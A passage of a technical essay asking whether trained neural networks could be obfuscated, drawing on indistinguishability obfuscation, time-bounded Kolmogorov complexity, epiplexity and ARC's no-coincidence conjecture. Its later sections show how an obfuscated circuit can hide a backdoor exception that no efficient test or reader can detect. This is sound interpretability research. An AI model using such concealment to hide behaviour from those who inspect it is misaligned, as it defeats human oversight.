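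By this standard, the smallest circuit for any function is already obfuscated. A learner that minimised the number of gates perfectly would output such a circuit, so someone who defines "obfuscated" as "produced by an indistinguishability obfuscator" can't use size to support the obfuscation premise. This is consistent with the lower bound of Lu and colleagues, which applies only to efficient obfuscators, because finding the smallest circuit takes exponential time.

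A perfect obfuscator is also unlikely to be efficient. As Canetti and colleagues note, Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that an efficient one would again imply NP = coNP, because the obfuscator's coin tosses would serve as short proofs that two circuits are equivalent. The obfuscator would have the same set of possible outputs for two equivalent circuits, so some choice of coin tosses for each would produce the same result, and anyone could check this by running the obfuscator twice. Circuits that compute different functions could never produce the same result.

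The objection looks much weaker because searching for the smallest circuit can satisfy the definition of iO perfectly and still reveal the secret. For the 256-bit password, the plain check and the hash check compute the same function if H never maps two passwords to the same value, so the search turns both into the same 256-gate circuit. Any 256-gate circuit for this function must use each input exactly once. A reader can start from an output of 1, work backwards gate by gate, and read off the password.

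An efficient obfuscator could not have done this because, as argued earlier, iO protects the password. That argument doesn't apply here because the search itself inverts H.

Goldwasser and Rothblum's *best-possible obfuscation* makes the difference precise. It requires that O(C) reveal no more than any circuit with the same size and function as C. Formally, there must be an efficient procedure S such that, for every such circuit C′, no efficient test can tell S(C′) from O(C). Anyone who can efficiently learn something from O(C) could then also learn it from C′ by applying S first.

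For efficient obfuscators, this standard is equivalent to iO. If O is an indistinguishability obfuscator, we can use O as S, since no efficient test can distinguish O(C′) from O(C). Conversely, let C₀ and C₁ be equivalent circuits of the same size. If O is best-possible, both O(C₀) and O(C₁) are indistinguishable from S(C₁), and therefore from each other.

The first half of this proof requires O to be efficient because S must be efficient. Without efficiency the implication fails, as the password check shows. If the plain check is padded to the size of the hash check, the two programs have the same size and function. The search reveals the password, but the hash check hides it. The search is therefore a perfect indistinguishability obfuscator that is far from best-possible.

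Best-possible obfuscation also explains why the earlier argument padded the plain check before obfuscating it. An efficient iO scheme is guaranteed to hide only as much as the least revealing equivalent circuit of the same size as its input, and every equivalent circuit with 256 gates reveals the password. (Jain and colleagues show how to replace such padding with a public random string, so the final program need not include the padding.) In the extreme case, as Canetti and colleagues point out, a circuit may be the only one of its size that computes its function, and an obfuscator can then satisfy iO by leaving it unchanged.

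The smallest circuit always hides which of the equivalent circuits someone started from. This protects a programmer's particular design, but it needn't be a problem for a reader who wants to know what the program does. The objection from minimal circuits matters only where every readable circuit is larger than the smallest one, or where several circuits tie for smallest and the search picks an unreadable one. In some of the cases above, minimising size helps the reader a great deal. It turns the hash check into a plain one, and the 4,000 checks against a random string, which almost certainly reject everything, into a circuit that just outputs 0.

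In other cases the smallest version of a program is harder to follow than a slightly larger one. The obvious way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. Strassen's method takes seven. It multiplies odd-looking sums of entries, whose purpose becomes clear only when the results are added and subtracted at the end. Someone who saw those seven products without explanation might not recognise them as matrix multiplication.

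## Descriptions that can be found in limited time

An exhaustive search can turn some obfuscated programs back into small readable ones, but it takes exponential time. Neither a training procedure nor anyone studying the trained network has nearly that much time. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count the time needed to find a description or to unpack it. Limiting the time to find the description makes a very large difference for obfuscated programs, while limiting the unpacking time makes almost none.

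### Charging for running time

The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Since long strings take longer to write out, t usually depends on the length of x. In 1984 Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges for time instead of capping it, which Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, state as

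Kt(x) = min (|Π| + ⌈log t⌉),

where the minimum covers every program Π and every t such that Π outputs x within t steps. A program may therefore run twice as long at the price of one bit. This exchange rate matches the cost of brute force. Running every program of length ℓ for t steps takes about 2^ℓ · t steps, and the logarithm of that is ℓ + log t. So Kt(x) is roughly the logarithm of the time it takes to find a description of x by trying all of them.

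Neither measure alone rules out obfuscation. Obfuscators are efficient by definition, so the recipe made up of the plain version, the obfuscator and the seed runs in a reasonable time. In the example with assumed sizes, the bound of 8,801,128 bits on K therefore also holds for K^t once t is large enough for the obfuscator to finish. Levin's measure adds 40 bits for a trillion steps and 80 bits for a trillion trillion, which is negligible next to the 801,128 bits that obfuscation adds.

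A very small t could change this. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) relies on functions that take T steps to compute and whose outputs have high K^t(f(x)|x) when t is much smaller than T. Even given x, no short program can produce f(x) in that little time. If obfuscators behaved like this, we could choose a t too small for any program to run one. But training also spends many steps on each weight, so a limit that strict might make ordinary trained networks count as complex too.

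Comparing the two kinds of complexity doesn't rule out obfuscation either. The *computational depth* of x is K^t(x) − K(x), the number of bits that unlimited time would save. Liu, Mazor and Pass, in *On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption*, explain why researchers consider deep strings unnatural. Random strings are shallow, because they can't be compressed even with unlimited time, and known results suggest that even finding a deep string takes a long time. If the recipe for an obfuscated program is close to its shortest description, the program is shallow too, because the recipe runs quickly. By this measure, the program is then as natural as any other output of an efficient process.

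### The gap as a definition of obfuscation

All these measures concern producing the obfuscated code from the plain version, but a reader has to recover the plain version from the obfuscated code. Let w be the obfuscated code and let d be the plain version together with its seed. Suppose that only one such pair produces w. Suppose also that the reader knows which obfuscator was used, as cryptographers normally assume, so the obfuscator's own code doesn't count toward the length of a description.

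With unlimited time, a few lines of code are enough to get from w to d. They go through all programs and seeds in order, run the obfuscator on each pair, and stop when the result is w. So K(d|w) is a small constant. With a time limit this search is impossible, and K^t(d|w) may be much larger. That suggests a definition: *w is an obfuscation of d if K^t(d|w) is much larger than K(d|w) for every feasible t.*

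A gap of 100 bits can hide a program of eight million bits, so "much larger" has to be interpreted carefully. If K^t(d|w) is at most k, one of fewer than 2^(k+1) programs outputs d from w within t steps. The reader can try them all and check each candidate by obfuscating it again and comparing the result with w. This takes about two million runs for k = 20, which is feasible, but it is infeasible for k = 100. Earlier, K^t seemed to understate security because a missing 128-bit seed counted as only 128 bits. That objection disappears if we treat the gap as an exponent instead of dividing it by the size of the program.

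For a single program, K^t(d|w) can be high even when d is easy to find with the right attack. If the attack takes 10,000 bits to write down, K^t(d|w) might be as high as 10,000, even though anyone who has the attack could run it. But the attack's length stays fixed as the programs grow, so a gap that grows faster than any multiple of log n, where n is the size of the program, rules out every efficient attack that always works.

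The password check passes this test. Let the password p consist of 256 random bits, and let w be the hash check, which contains only h = H(p). Trying all passwords recovers p, so K(p|w) is a constant. K^t(p|w) is at most slightly over 256, because a program can simply contain p in full.

It can't be much lower. Suppose that K^t(p|w) were at most k for half of all passwords. An attacker could then pick a program of at most k bits at random, run it, and find the password with probability at least 2^(−k−2). If no attack on H does better than guessing, an attack of t = 2⁶⁰ steps succeeds with probability at most about 2⁶⁰ / 2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹⁹⁶. So k must be at least about 194, and the gap is most of the password's length. The plain check contains p, so both complexities are constants there and the gap is small.

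The definition gives the wrong answer in other cases. An "obfuscator" could leave the plain version untouched and append the output of a pseudorandom generator as a comment. Nobody could recover the seed from the comment, so the gap would be about 128 bits even though anyone could read the program. An easy repair is to leave the seed out of d and require that the plain version itself be hard to find.

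The gap can miss obfuscation when the plain version is short. For the 4,000 checks against a random string, the plain version is almost certainly a program that just outputs 0. That program takes only a few bits to write down, with or without w, so K^t(d|w) is tiny and there is no gap. But if the local function is a pseudorandom generator, no efficient reader can tell that this program is equivalent to the checks. The gap leaves out this difficulty because it counts only the bits a reader lacks, and this reader lacks a reason to believe that the short program is the right one.

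The definition also requires us to specify d. Someone who obfuscates a program knows its d. For a trained network, we could take d to be the smallest equivalent network, but then nobody knows d or has a practical way to calculate K^t(d|w).

### Symmetry of information

In classical Kolmogorov complexity, it doesn't matter which of two strings we describe first. For all strings x and y of n bits,

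K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x) = K(y) + K(x|y),

up to an error of order log n. It follows that x contains as much information about y as y does about x. Kolmogorov and Levin proved this theorem, called *symmetry of information*, with an exhaustive search, so their proof doesn't carry over to K^t.

If one-way functions exist, the time-bounded version can't hold in general. Let x be 1,000 random bits and let y = f(x), where f is a one-way function that maps the strings of 1,000 bits onto themselves without collisions. Ignoring small terms, the descriptions have these lengths:

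| What we describe | No time limit | Time limit t |
|---|---|---|
| x and y together | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| x, then y given x | 1,000 + 0 | 1,000 + 0 |
| y, then x given y | 1,000 + 0 | 1,000 + K^t(x given y), which is large |

Starting with y uses more bits than necessary, because y determines x but gives no quick way to compute it. An obfuscated program w likewise determines its plain version d but gives no quick way to compute it, so the gap between K^t(d|w) and K(d|w) is an example of this asymmetry.

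Longpré, Mocas and Watanabe had shown in the 1990s that time-bounded symmetry of information would rule out one-way functions. Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues (2023), in *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information*, proved a converse for typical pairs of strings. Their theorem uses a version of K^t with public randomness. Let pK^t(x) be the smallest k such that, for at least two thirds of all random strings r of length t, some program of at most k bits outputs x within t steps when it is given r. Then the following statements are equivalent:

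1. Infinitely-often one-way functions do not exist. (These need only be hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, not at every large one.)
2. For every efficient process that samples pairs (x, y) of n-bit strings, and every polynomial q, there is a polynomial p such that, for every computable time bound t(n) ≥ p(n) and all large enough n,

   pK^t(x, y) ≥ pK^t(x|y) + pK^t(y) − log t(n)

   with probability at least 1 − 1/q(n).

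A similar equivalence holds for ordinary one-way functions if the inequality only has to hold at infinitely many lengths. In short, one-way functions exist exactly when symmetry of information fails for a noticeable share of the pairs that some efficient process produces.

Another theorem by Hirahara and colleagues concerns the gap itself. Let rK^t(x|y) be the length of the shortest randomised program that, given y, outputs x within t steps with probability at least 2/3. They consider the inequality

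rK^(p(n))(x|y) ≤ K(x|y) + log p(n),

where p grows somewhat faster than a polynomial. It holds for nearly all pairs from every efficient process exactly when no infinitely-often one-way function withstands attacks with that kind of running time. Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima (2024), in *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, extended the results to the usual polynomial limits. Without one-way functions, K, pK^t and rK^t nearly agree on average.

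These theorems make the gap a reasonable candidate for defining obfuscation. If one-way functions didn't exist, then for typical pairs (d, w) from any efficient obfuscator, a program of order log n bits would quickly compute d from w. Programs that short are few enough for a reader to try them all. If one-way functions do exist, some efficient process produces pairs with a gap. Training is also an efficient process, but the theorems don't show that it produces such pairs.

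Some forms of asymmetry can be proved without any assumption. According to Goldberg and colleagues, Ronneburger proved in 2004 that symmetry of information fails for Kt, and *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations* (Hu, Manor and Oliveira, 2026) proves the same for its randomised version. But Levin's measure gives running time so little weight that it allows exponentially long computations, and these proofs show only that some pairs violate symmetry. For typical pairs, *One-Way Functions and pKt Complexity* (Hirahara, Lu and Oliveira) again shows that the failure of symmetry is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions.

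Work by Goldberg and colleagues on nondeterministic programs helps explain the source of the asymmetry. Such a program can make guesses, provided that every guess leads either to the right string or to a report of failure, and at least one guess succeeds. For the obfuscated w, the program guesses d, obfuscates it, and outputs d only if the result is w. This takes a few lines, so the gap disappears. They prove that symmetry of information holds on average for randomised measures of this kind. Checking a guess is easy, but the short program doesn't show how to find the correct one, so the usual cryptographic asymmetry comes from the work of searching.

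### Telling whether a string is simple

If training favoured networks with a low K^t, it would need some way to respond to K^t, or to produce low values without measuring them. Measuring K^t is hard in general. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, where ε is a positive constant, the following are equivalent:

1. One-way functions exist.
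2. K^t is *mildly hard on average*: there is a polynomial p such that every efficient randomised algorithm fails to compute K^t(x) for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings x, for all large enough n.

The word "mildly" matters because an algorithm that always outputs n is usually almost right. Only about one in a thousand strings of 1,000 bits can be shortened by more than ten bits. Liu and Pass show that, if one-way functions exist, efficient algorithms can't do much better than this trivial estimate. The hard cases are the rare strings that have a short description.

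To get a one-way function from the hardness of K^t, Liu and Pass use a function f that takes a number ℓ and a string of bits. It runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, then outputs ℓ together with the program's output. An algorithm that inverts f could be used to find K^t(z) by trying it on (ℓ, z) for each ℓ in increasing order and stopping at the first ℓ that works. The input it finds would also contain a shortest program for z. The inverter only needs to work on typical outputs of f. Every z of n bits has a program of at most n + c bits, for some constant c, so f outputs z with ℓ = K^t(z) at least about 1/(n·2^c) times as often as n coin tosses would produce z. Failures that are rare enough among the outputs of f are therefore also rare among random strings.

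For the other direction, the output of a pseudorandom generator has low K^t, since the seed and the generator's code describe it, while a random string almost always has high K^t. An algorithm that always computed K^t correctly would therefore break the generator. But an algorithm that is only usually correct might fail on exactly the pseudorandom strings, because they are so rare. Liu and Pass avoid this problem with a generator that adds only about log n bits to its seed and loses only about log n bits of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are then common enough that the algorithm can't fail on nearly all of them.

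*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets the theorem as a limit on information, in that efficient procedures can't reliably recover the length of the short description from the string alone. The same limit applies to obfuscated programs, because no efficient test can distinguish a seeded obfuscation from one made with truly random bits. An efficient training procedure therefore can't reliably select the seeded kind for its lower K^t.

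Training could still favour a low K^t without measuring it. Liu and Pass's function f does this because it runs random programs, and the outputs of short programs turn up more often. But f does not use data, whereas a learner has to find a program that fits its examples. Running random programs until one fitted would take far too long.

Having a program's code can make learning easier than having only its outputs. Liu and colleagues compare two learners who want to predict the labels that a program attaches to its examples. One has only the examples, and the other also has the program's code. In both cases a small circuit predicts nearly every label, and the program and the circuit together have a computational depth of at most 2 log n. With only the examples, the problem is hard in the worst case exactly when one-way functions exist. With the code as well, it is hard exactly when there is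 public-key encryption, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Cryptographers can build public-key encryption from only a handful of hard problems, and nobody knows whether one-way functions are enough. Hiding a rule from someone who has the code may therefore require a stronger assumption than hiding it from someone who has only examples.

### Structure and randomness for a limited observer

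K^t gives pseudorandom strings a low score although no efficient observer can find anything simple in them. Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues applied to cellular automata, takes the observer's position instead. To define it, they consider a random object X, such as a data set, and all programs P that can, within T steps, both generate samples and calculate the probability P(x) of any given x. The best of these programs, P*, minimises

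|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the model. The *epiplexity* of X, S_T(X) = |P*|, measures the structure that the model captures. The *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)], measures what remains random to an observer with this much time.

A thousand fair coin tosses have an epiplexity of a few bits, because a program that gives every string the same probability is very short, and a time-bounded entropy of 1,000 bits. If X alternates between 0 and 1 and only its first bit is random, both quantities are small. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator looks like coin tosses in this sense. If it has n bits and efficient tests have an advantage of at most ε, then

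n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε,

for polynomial T and a constant c.

We can score obfuscated code in a similar way. Suppose we obfuscate the fixed plain version from the example using a random seed. For any efficient model P, log 1/P(w) can be computed efficiently, so its average must be nearly the same for seeded programs as for programs made with real coin tosses. Otherwise, it would give an efficient test for telling the two apart. With real coin tosses, the average is at least the true entropy, which is about a trillion bits if different tosses give different programs. So S_T + H_T for seeded programs must also be at least about a trillion bits, which is over 100,000 times the bound on K^t.

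The obfuscation premise is plausible only if M is the time-bounded entropy or the sum of that entropy and the epiplexity. If M were the epiplexity alone, obfuscated code might count as simpler than plain code, which would make the premise false. Most of the trillion bits would count as randomness. An efficient model could learn little from obfuscated code beyond the uniform format that the obfuscator imposes, and a short program can probably describe that format. A collection of ordinary readable programs could easily have a higher epiplexity, because it contains many regularities that a model can absorb gradually.

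The score also depends on averaging over seeds. For a single obfuscated program w, the best model may contain the recipe and output w with certainty. The time-bounded entropy is then zero, and the epiplexity is about K^T(w), below nine million bits. The definition limits how long a model may run but not how long someone may search for it. To give a single network a high score, we would have to specify which other networks it might have been, such as those the same training procedure would produce from other random starting weights.

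Finzi and colleagues also define conditional versions, S_T(Y|X) and H_T(Y|X), for a model that predicts labels Y from inputs X. These measure a program's behaviour, so an obfuscated program and its plain version get the same score. If the plain version is fast enough, the shortest model that predicts the behaviour won't be the obfuscated one. But as with K, training may not find the shortest model.

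Finzi and colleagues can't search through all programs, so they train neural networks and estimate how much information the trained networks contain. One method encodes the training data token by token, using the network's current predictions, and updates the network after each token. A receiver who starts with the same network and makes the same updates ends up with the same weights, so the sender doesn't have to transmit them. The method then takes the total length of the encoded data and subtracts the number of bits the final network would need to encode the same tokens, which gives an estimate of how much the network has learned. This estimate is the area under the training curve that served as a rough measure for Rules 15, 30 and 54.

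### What training would have to favour

If "simple" means that an efficient observer can find the plain version, obfuscated code is complex almost by definition. The obfuscation premise then needs little further argument, at least where the plain version is long enough for the gap to show. The whole conclusion therefore depends on the training premise, which is now the claim that training favours networks whose plain versions someone could feasibly find.

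One could try to make the training premise true by definition too. Finzi and colleagues mention that their measure could be limited to models that a given optimisation procedure can reach with a given type of network. Everything that training produces would then be simple in the sense of being reachable. But the obfuscation premise would become the claim that training can't reach obfuscated networks, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

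Limited training time does not guarantee that limited observers can understand the result, because an obfuscator also runs in limited time. It starts from the plain version, produces w, and discards the information that would lead back. A training procedure starts from examples and random weights, so it would have to reach w differently.

Training might first produce the plain version and scramble it later. An objective that scores only outputs doesn't reward scrambling, and any copy of the weights saved before the scrambling would still contain the plain version. Training might instead reach w without passing through anything simpler. Then no earlier copy would contain the plain version, and the efficiency of training would not guarantee that a reader could find it.

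A theorem about learning shows that something like this can happen with very simple rules. Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* considers labelled examples with n-bit inputs and proves that it is NP-hard, under randomised reductions, to distinguish two cases. In the first, an efficient program of s bits gives every label correctly by computing the XOR of certain input bits. In the second, even programs that are longer by a factor that grows with n, with no limit on running time, do hardly better than guessing. Finding some XOR that fits the labels is easy with Gaussian elimination, but it is hard to decide whether a much shorter program could describe such an XOR.

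An efficient learner could therefore fit the examples perfectly with a rule far longer than necessary, and neither the learner nor a reader would have a general method for discovering this. The theorem concerns the worst case, so typical data may be easier. A reader can also see that the long rule is an XOR and list the input bits it uses, missing only the pattern that would shorten the list, so the rule is not obfuscated in any troublesome sense.

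## Whether a short program has a short explanation

A short description is enough to rebuild a program, but it may not explain why the program behaves as it does. Paul Christiano gives an example in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, using Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead at the next step. These rules take perhaps 200 bits to state, yet the only explanation for some correlation between cells might be the behaviour of one pattern of 250 cells. That explanation would be longer than the rules, and there is no limit to how much longer an explanation can be.

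The Game of Life example matters to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) because ARC hopes to find explanations of a network's behaviour while the network trains. If an explanation never needed more parameters than the network, a random search would take no longer to find the explanation than to find the network. But the example shows that an explanation can be larger than what it explains.

Christiano replies that a different search can find these patterns. For example, *gliders* are small patterns that travel diagonally and can create correlations between distant cells. On a randomly filled grid, they create a large correlation only if the grid is big enough for gliders to emerge often by chance. Someone who watches random cells for as much computing time as the model uses to simulate them will therefore find gliders too. An exact arrangement of 250 cells appears by chance at only about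 one place in 2²⁵⁰, so simulating a random grid on which it mattered would take an astronomical amount of computation. If someone placed the pattern deliberately, its 250 bits would be part of the program, which would then be longer than 200 bits.

Christiano's general conjecture is that finding an explanation is no harder than finding the model and running it. ARC had no clear counterexample when he wrote this, but obfuscated programs are an obvious place to look for one.

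### Measuring an explanation in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't require an explanation to be a proof, or even to be something a person could follow. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a proof about a network must allow for every way its parts could interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Proving that something has no structure is also very hard. For example, nobody can prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but anyone who treats the digits as random will estimate a tenth. ARC's *heuristic explanations* are estimates of this kind. They treat everything as random except the structure someone has pointed out, and pointing out more structure can overturn them.

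ARC compares such explanations by *surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits. The first counts the free choices in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who accepts the explanation. ARC's example is an eight-input circuit that always outputs 1. Its two halves have seven gates each and read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. All the gates are ANDs and ORs, with NOTs scattered among them.

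| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, so it gives 1 three quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOTs in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The first row has 256 bits because the circuit could have output 0 or 1 on each of its 256 inputs. The explanation in the last row is complete. One half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other, so one of them always outputs 1.

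Explaining a circuit differs from finding the shortest program with the same behaviour. Hilton points out that such a search would produce a circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs 1, which doesn't explain why the original circuit outputs 1. Hilton also concedes that the bit count depends on an arbitrary choice. Noticing the OR takes one bit only if we assume that ANDs and ORs were equally likely, and ARC has not settled how to choose such assumptions.

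If surprise accounting counts only free choices, obfuscated programs have short explanations. Suppose the terabyte program from the earlier example has 64 input bits and always outputs 1, and its plain version obviously does the same. With no explanation, the surprise is 2⁶⁴ bits, or about 18 quintillion. The recipe from that example takes at most 8,801,128 bits and leaves no surprise. So if M is the length of the shortest explanation, the obfuscation premise has the same problem as with Kolmogorov complexity.

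### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's belief that explanations exist goes back to Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, Gowers would expect some argument, perhaps short of a proof, to make this unsurprising.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. For a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, let P(C) be the property that *no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros*. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that takes C and an advice string π, such that:

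1. for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
2. for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

ARC suggests a random circuit with n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into groups of three and applies one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible three-bit functions to each group.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, suppose that a random circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all the strings of 3n bits. (Whether it does so, as far as efficient tests can tell, is itself a conjecture.) There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is

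(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, we would expect about a million such inputs, and the chance of having none is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰. There are fewer than 10⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ circuits of the suggested size, so we shouldn't expect any of them to have P by chance.

Some circuits do have P, though. For example, a row of NOT gates flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The conjecture is based on the idea that every circuit with P has it because of some structure that an advice string can describe.

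ARC chose the property after rejecting two simpler ones. The first was that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. This isn't surprising, because some natural kinds of random circuit mostly compute constant functions. A verifier could also check it well enough by trying a few inputs. The second was that a circuit from 2n bits to n bits never outputs all zeros. Trying inputs is no longer an adequate check, but the property is still unsurprising for the same reason.

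### Why the verifier may make mistakes

If the second condition covered every circuit without P, instead of 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC also considers false. ARC shows this by building an arbitrary circuit K, with n inputs and one output, into a reversible circuit. The reversible circuit splits its input into three n-bit parts, a, b and c. It changes only c, flipping every bit of it if K(a) = 0 and none if K(a) = 1. It therefore has P exactly when K outputs 0 on every input. A verifier that never made mistakes could then certify any K that always outputs 0, and every problem in coNP reduces to checking whether a circuit always outputs 0.

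A verifier that is allowed to make mistakes has an easier task. Hilton explains that it only has to find some structure that distinguishes the circuit from random ones and *could* give it P. It might start by ruling out that a circuit is random if its gates occur in unusual proportions. Suppose that a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Then only 2ⁿ different strings matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so the circuit has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier must accept the 37% of such circuits that have P, and ARC expects it to accept the rest as well because they have the same structure. If V accepts a circuit with some advice string, that is therefore evidence for P, but the circuit may still violate P.

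### The seed as a certificate

Obfuscation seems at first to cast doubt on the conjecture. Let C₀ be a row of NOT gates, and obfuscate it with an obfuscator O for reversible circuits, such as the one Canetti and colleagues hope to build from local mixing. The resulting circuit, w, computes the same function as C₀, so it also has P, but its code is supposed to hide why.

The conjecture survives because the verifier receives advice. Let the advice be C₀ together with the seed s. The verifier can then:

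1. run O on C₀, using G(s) as the coin tosses;
2. check that the result is w, bit for bit;
3. check that C₀ has P, which is obvious from the NOT gates.

The three checks take polynomial time because O is efficient. If C₀ has P for a less obvious reason, the advice can include a string that explains why. The advice could also contain a full record of O's coin tosses instead of the seed, since an efficient obfuscator makes only polynomially many. The second condition also holds because O preserves the function, so any circuit that passes the three checks has P, and random circuits almost never have P.

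This works for any particular obfuscator. A single verifier for all obfuscators is harder to construct, because it has one polynomial time limit and some obfuscators might run longer than that.

The advice doesn't have to refer to P. Suppose V accepts C whenever the advice is a program that outputs C within the time limit and is at least ten bits shorter than the standard encoding of C. Fewer than one in 500 random circuits have such a program, so this rule meets the 99% condition. V also accepts every seeded obfuscation whose recipe is short enough, although the advice doesn't explain why the circuit has P. ARC acknowledges that its formal statement permits advice with no natural interpretation as structure. The difficult circuits for the conjecture are therefore those that have P but no short program that outputs them quickly.

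If P is as rare as ARC believes, every circuit with P has a shorter description when computation time is unlimited. A program can list all circuits of the right size that have P, and a circuit's position in that list takes fewer bits to write down than the circuit itself. So the difficult circuits are those whose K^t is noticeably larger than their K.

### Looking for the certificate in the code

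Someone who has only w may be unable to find the advice. ARC's construction with three parts shows why. Let K be the program that accepts a if G(a) = y, where G is a pseudorandom generator from n bits to 2n bits, and let F_y be the reversible circuit that hides K. It flips c unless G(a) = y. Let F be a circuit of the same size that always flips c, and let O be an indistinguishability obfuscator for such circuits. Now compare three obfuscated circuits:

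- **O(F)** has P.
- **O(F_y) with y from coin tosses** almost certainly has P too, because G almost certainly never outputs y. F_y then computes the same function as F, so no efficient test can tell this circuit from O(F).
- **O(F_y) with y = G(a\*)** for a secret a\* does not have P, because an input (a\*, b, 00…0) comes out unchanged. But no efficient test can tell it from the circuit with a random y, or the test would break G.

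So no efficient test can distinguish O(F), which has P, from the last circuit, which doesn't. An efficient method for recovering F and the seed from O(F) would give us such a test. Everything O makes from F has P, so the method could never produce valid advice for the last circuit. So although the advice for O(F) exists and is easy to check, nobody can efficiently extract it from the code.

A reader could still guess from a few test inputs that O(F) flips its last n bits. But the reader can't get any assurance that there is no hidden exception, such as a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study that problem directly in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*.

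This example does not strictly contradict Christiano's conjecture, which is about how hard a model is to explain relative to how hard it is to *find*. Whoever made O(F) started with F and the seed, and could have kept them as an explanation. ARC likewise expects that it will need to optimise explanations in parallel with training, so that they account for how the model came about, including any backdoors.

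For a network that changes in small steps, Christiano needs each step to require no more change in the explanation than in the network. If training scrambled a plain version by local mixing, the explanation could be kept up to date from a record of the replacements. Without a plain version to start from, there might be no such record. ARC's conjecture also doesn't require the advice strings to be easy to find, even during training.

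### Objections and attempts to settle the conjecture

Neyman says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* cites Wolfram's view that many simple systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that there is no quicker way to learn what they do than to run them. On this view, most true statements have no better explanation than that someone checked them. For example, if we pick a complicated cellular automaton and it is still running after 15,000 steps, there may be no further explanation for why it hasn't stopped.

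Hilton replies that the principle doesn't apply to facts like that. Ten bits can specify about a thousand statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and none of those needs a reason. The principle covers only coincidences too unlikely for this kind of luck to explain. By that standard, the even balance of 0s and 1s in Rule 30's centre column needs no special reason, but it would need one if the column eventually alternated between 0 and 1 forever.

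Another objection is that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. Hilton answers that a reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians understand heuristically why this is, but can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Hadamard conjecture is a harder case for the informal principle. It states that for every multiple of four, there is a square table with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians widely expect it to be true, but no one knows a simple heuristic argument for it. Someone who holds that every such fact has a simple reason must suppose that the conjecture is false or that no one has found the reason.

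Experimental evidence is limited. Neyman reports that ARC sampled small reversible circuits with property P, and that the structure responsible for the property was obvious at a glance. He adds that this doesn't settle the question for large circuits. The result is also weak evidence about obfuscation, because small circuits have no room for it.

Disproving the conjecture would be difficult. One commenter suggests that it may be impossible, because anyone who exhibited a family of counterexamples would have to prove that they have property P, and that proof could serve as advice. Neyman points out that this covers only constructive refutations. Someone might instead show that every verifier fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* notes that any refutation would prove P ≠ NP. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true,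 is impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. ARC still thinks it realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works.

The same post on amplification tries to raise the 99%. It converts the circuits that V wrongly accepts into new circuits and runs V on those too. If a fixed share of the new circuits fail this second test, repeating the process makes the error as small as desired, although the bound on the running time may grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The result depends on an extra assumption about the conversions, which Hilton sees no reason yet to believe. Neyman observes that a stronger version of the argument would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, and doubts that this would be easy to show. The post concludes that the conjecture is probably false.

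### Explaining a network trained on data

Even if the conjecture is true, a trained network differs from a random circuit with a surprising property because part of the network's behaviour comes from facts about the world. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network explains why Obama became famous. Neyman responds that the explanation would include such regularities, learned from the data just as the network learned them.

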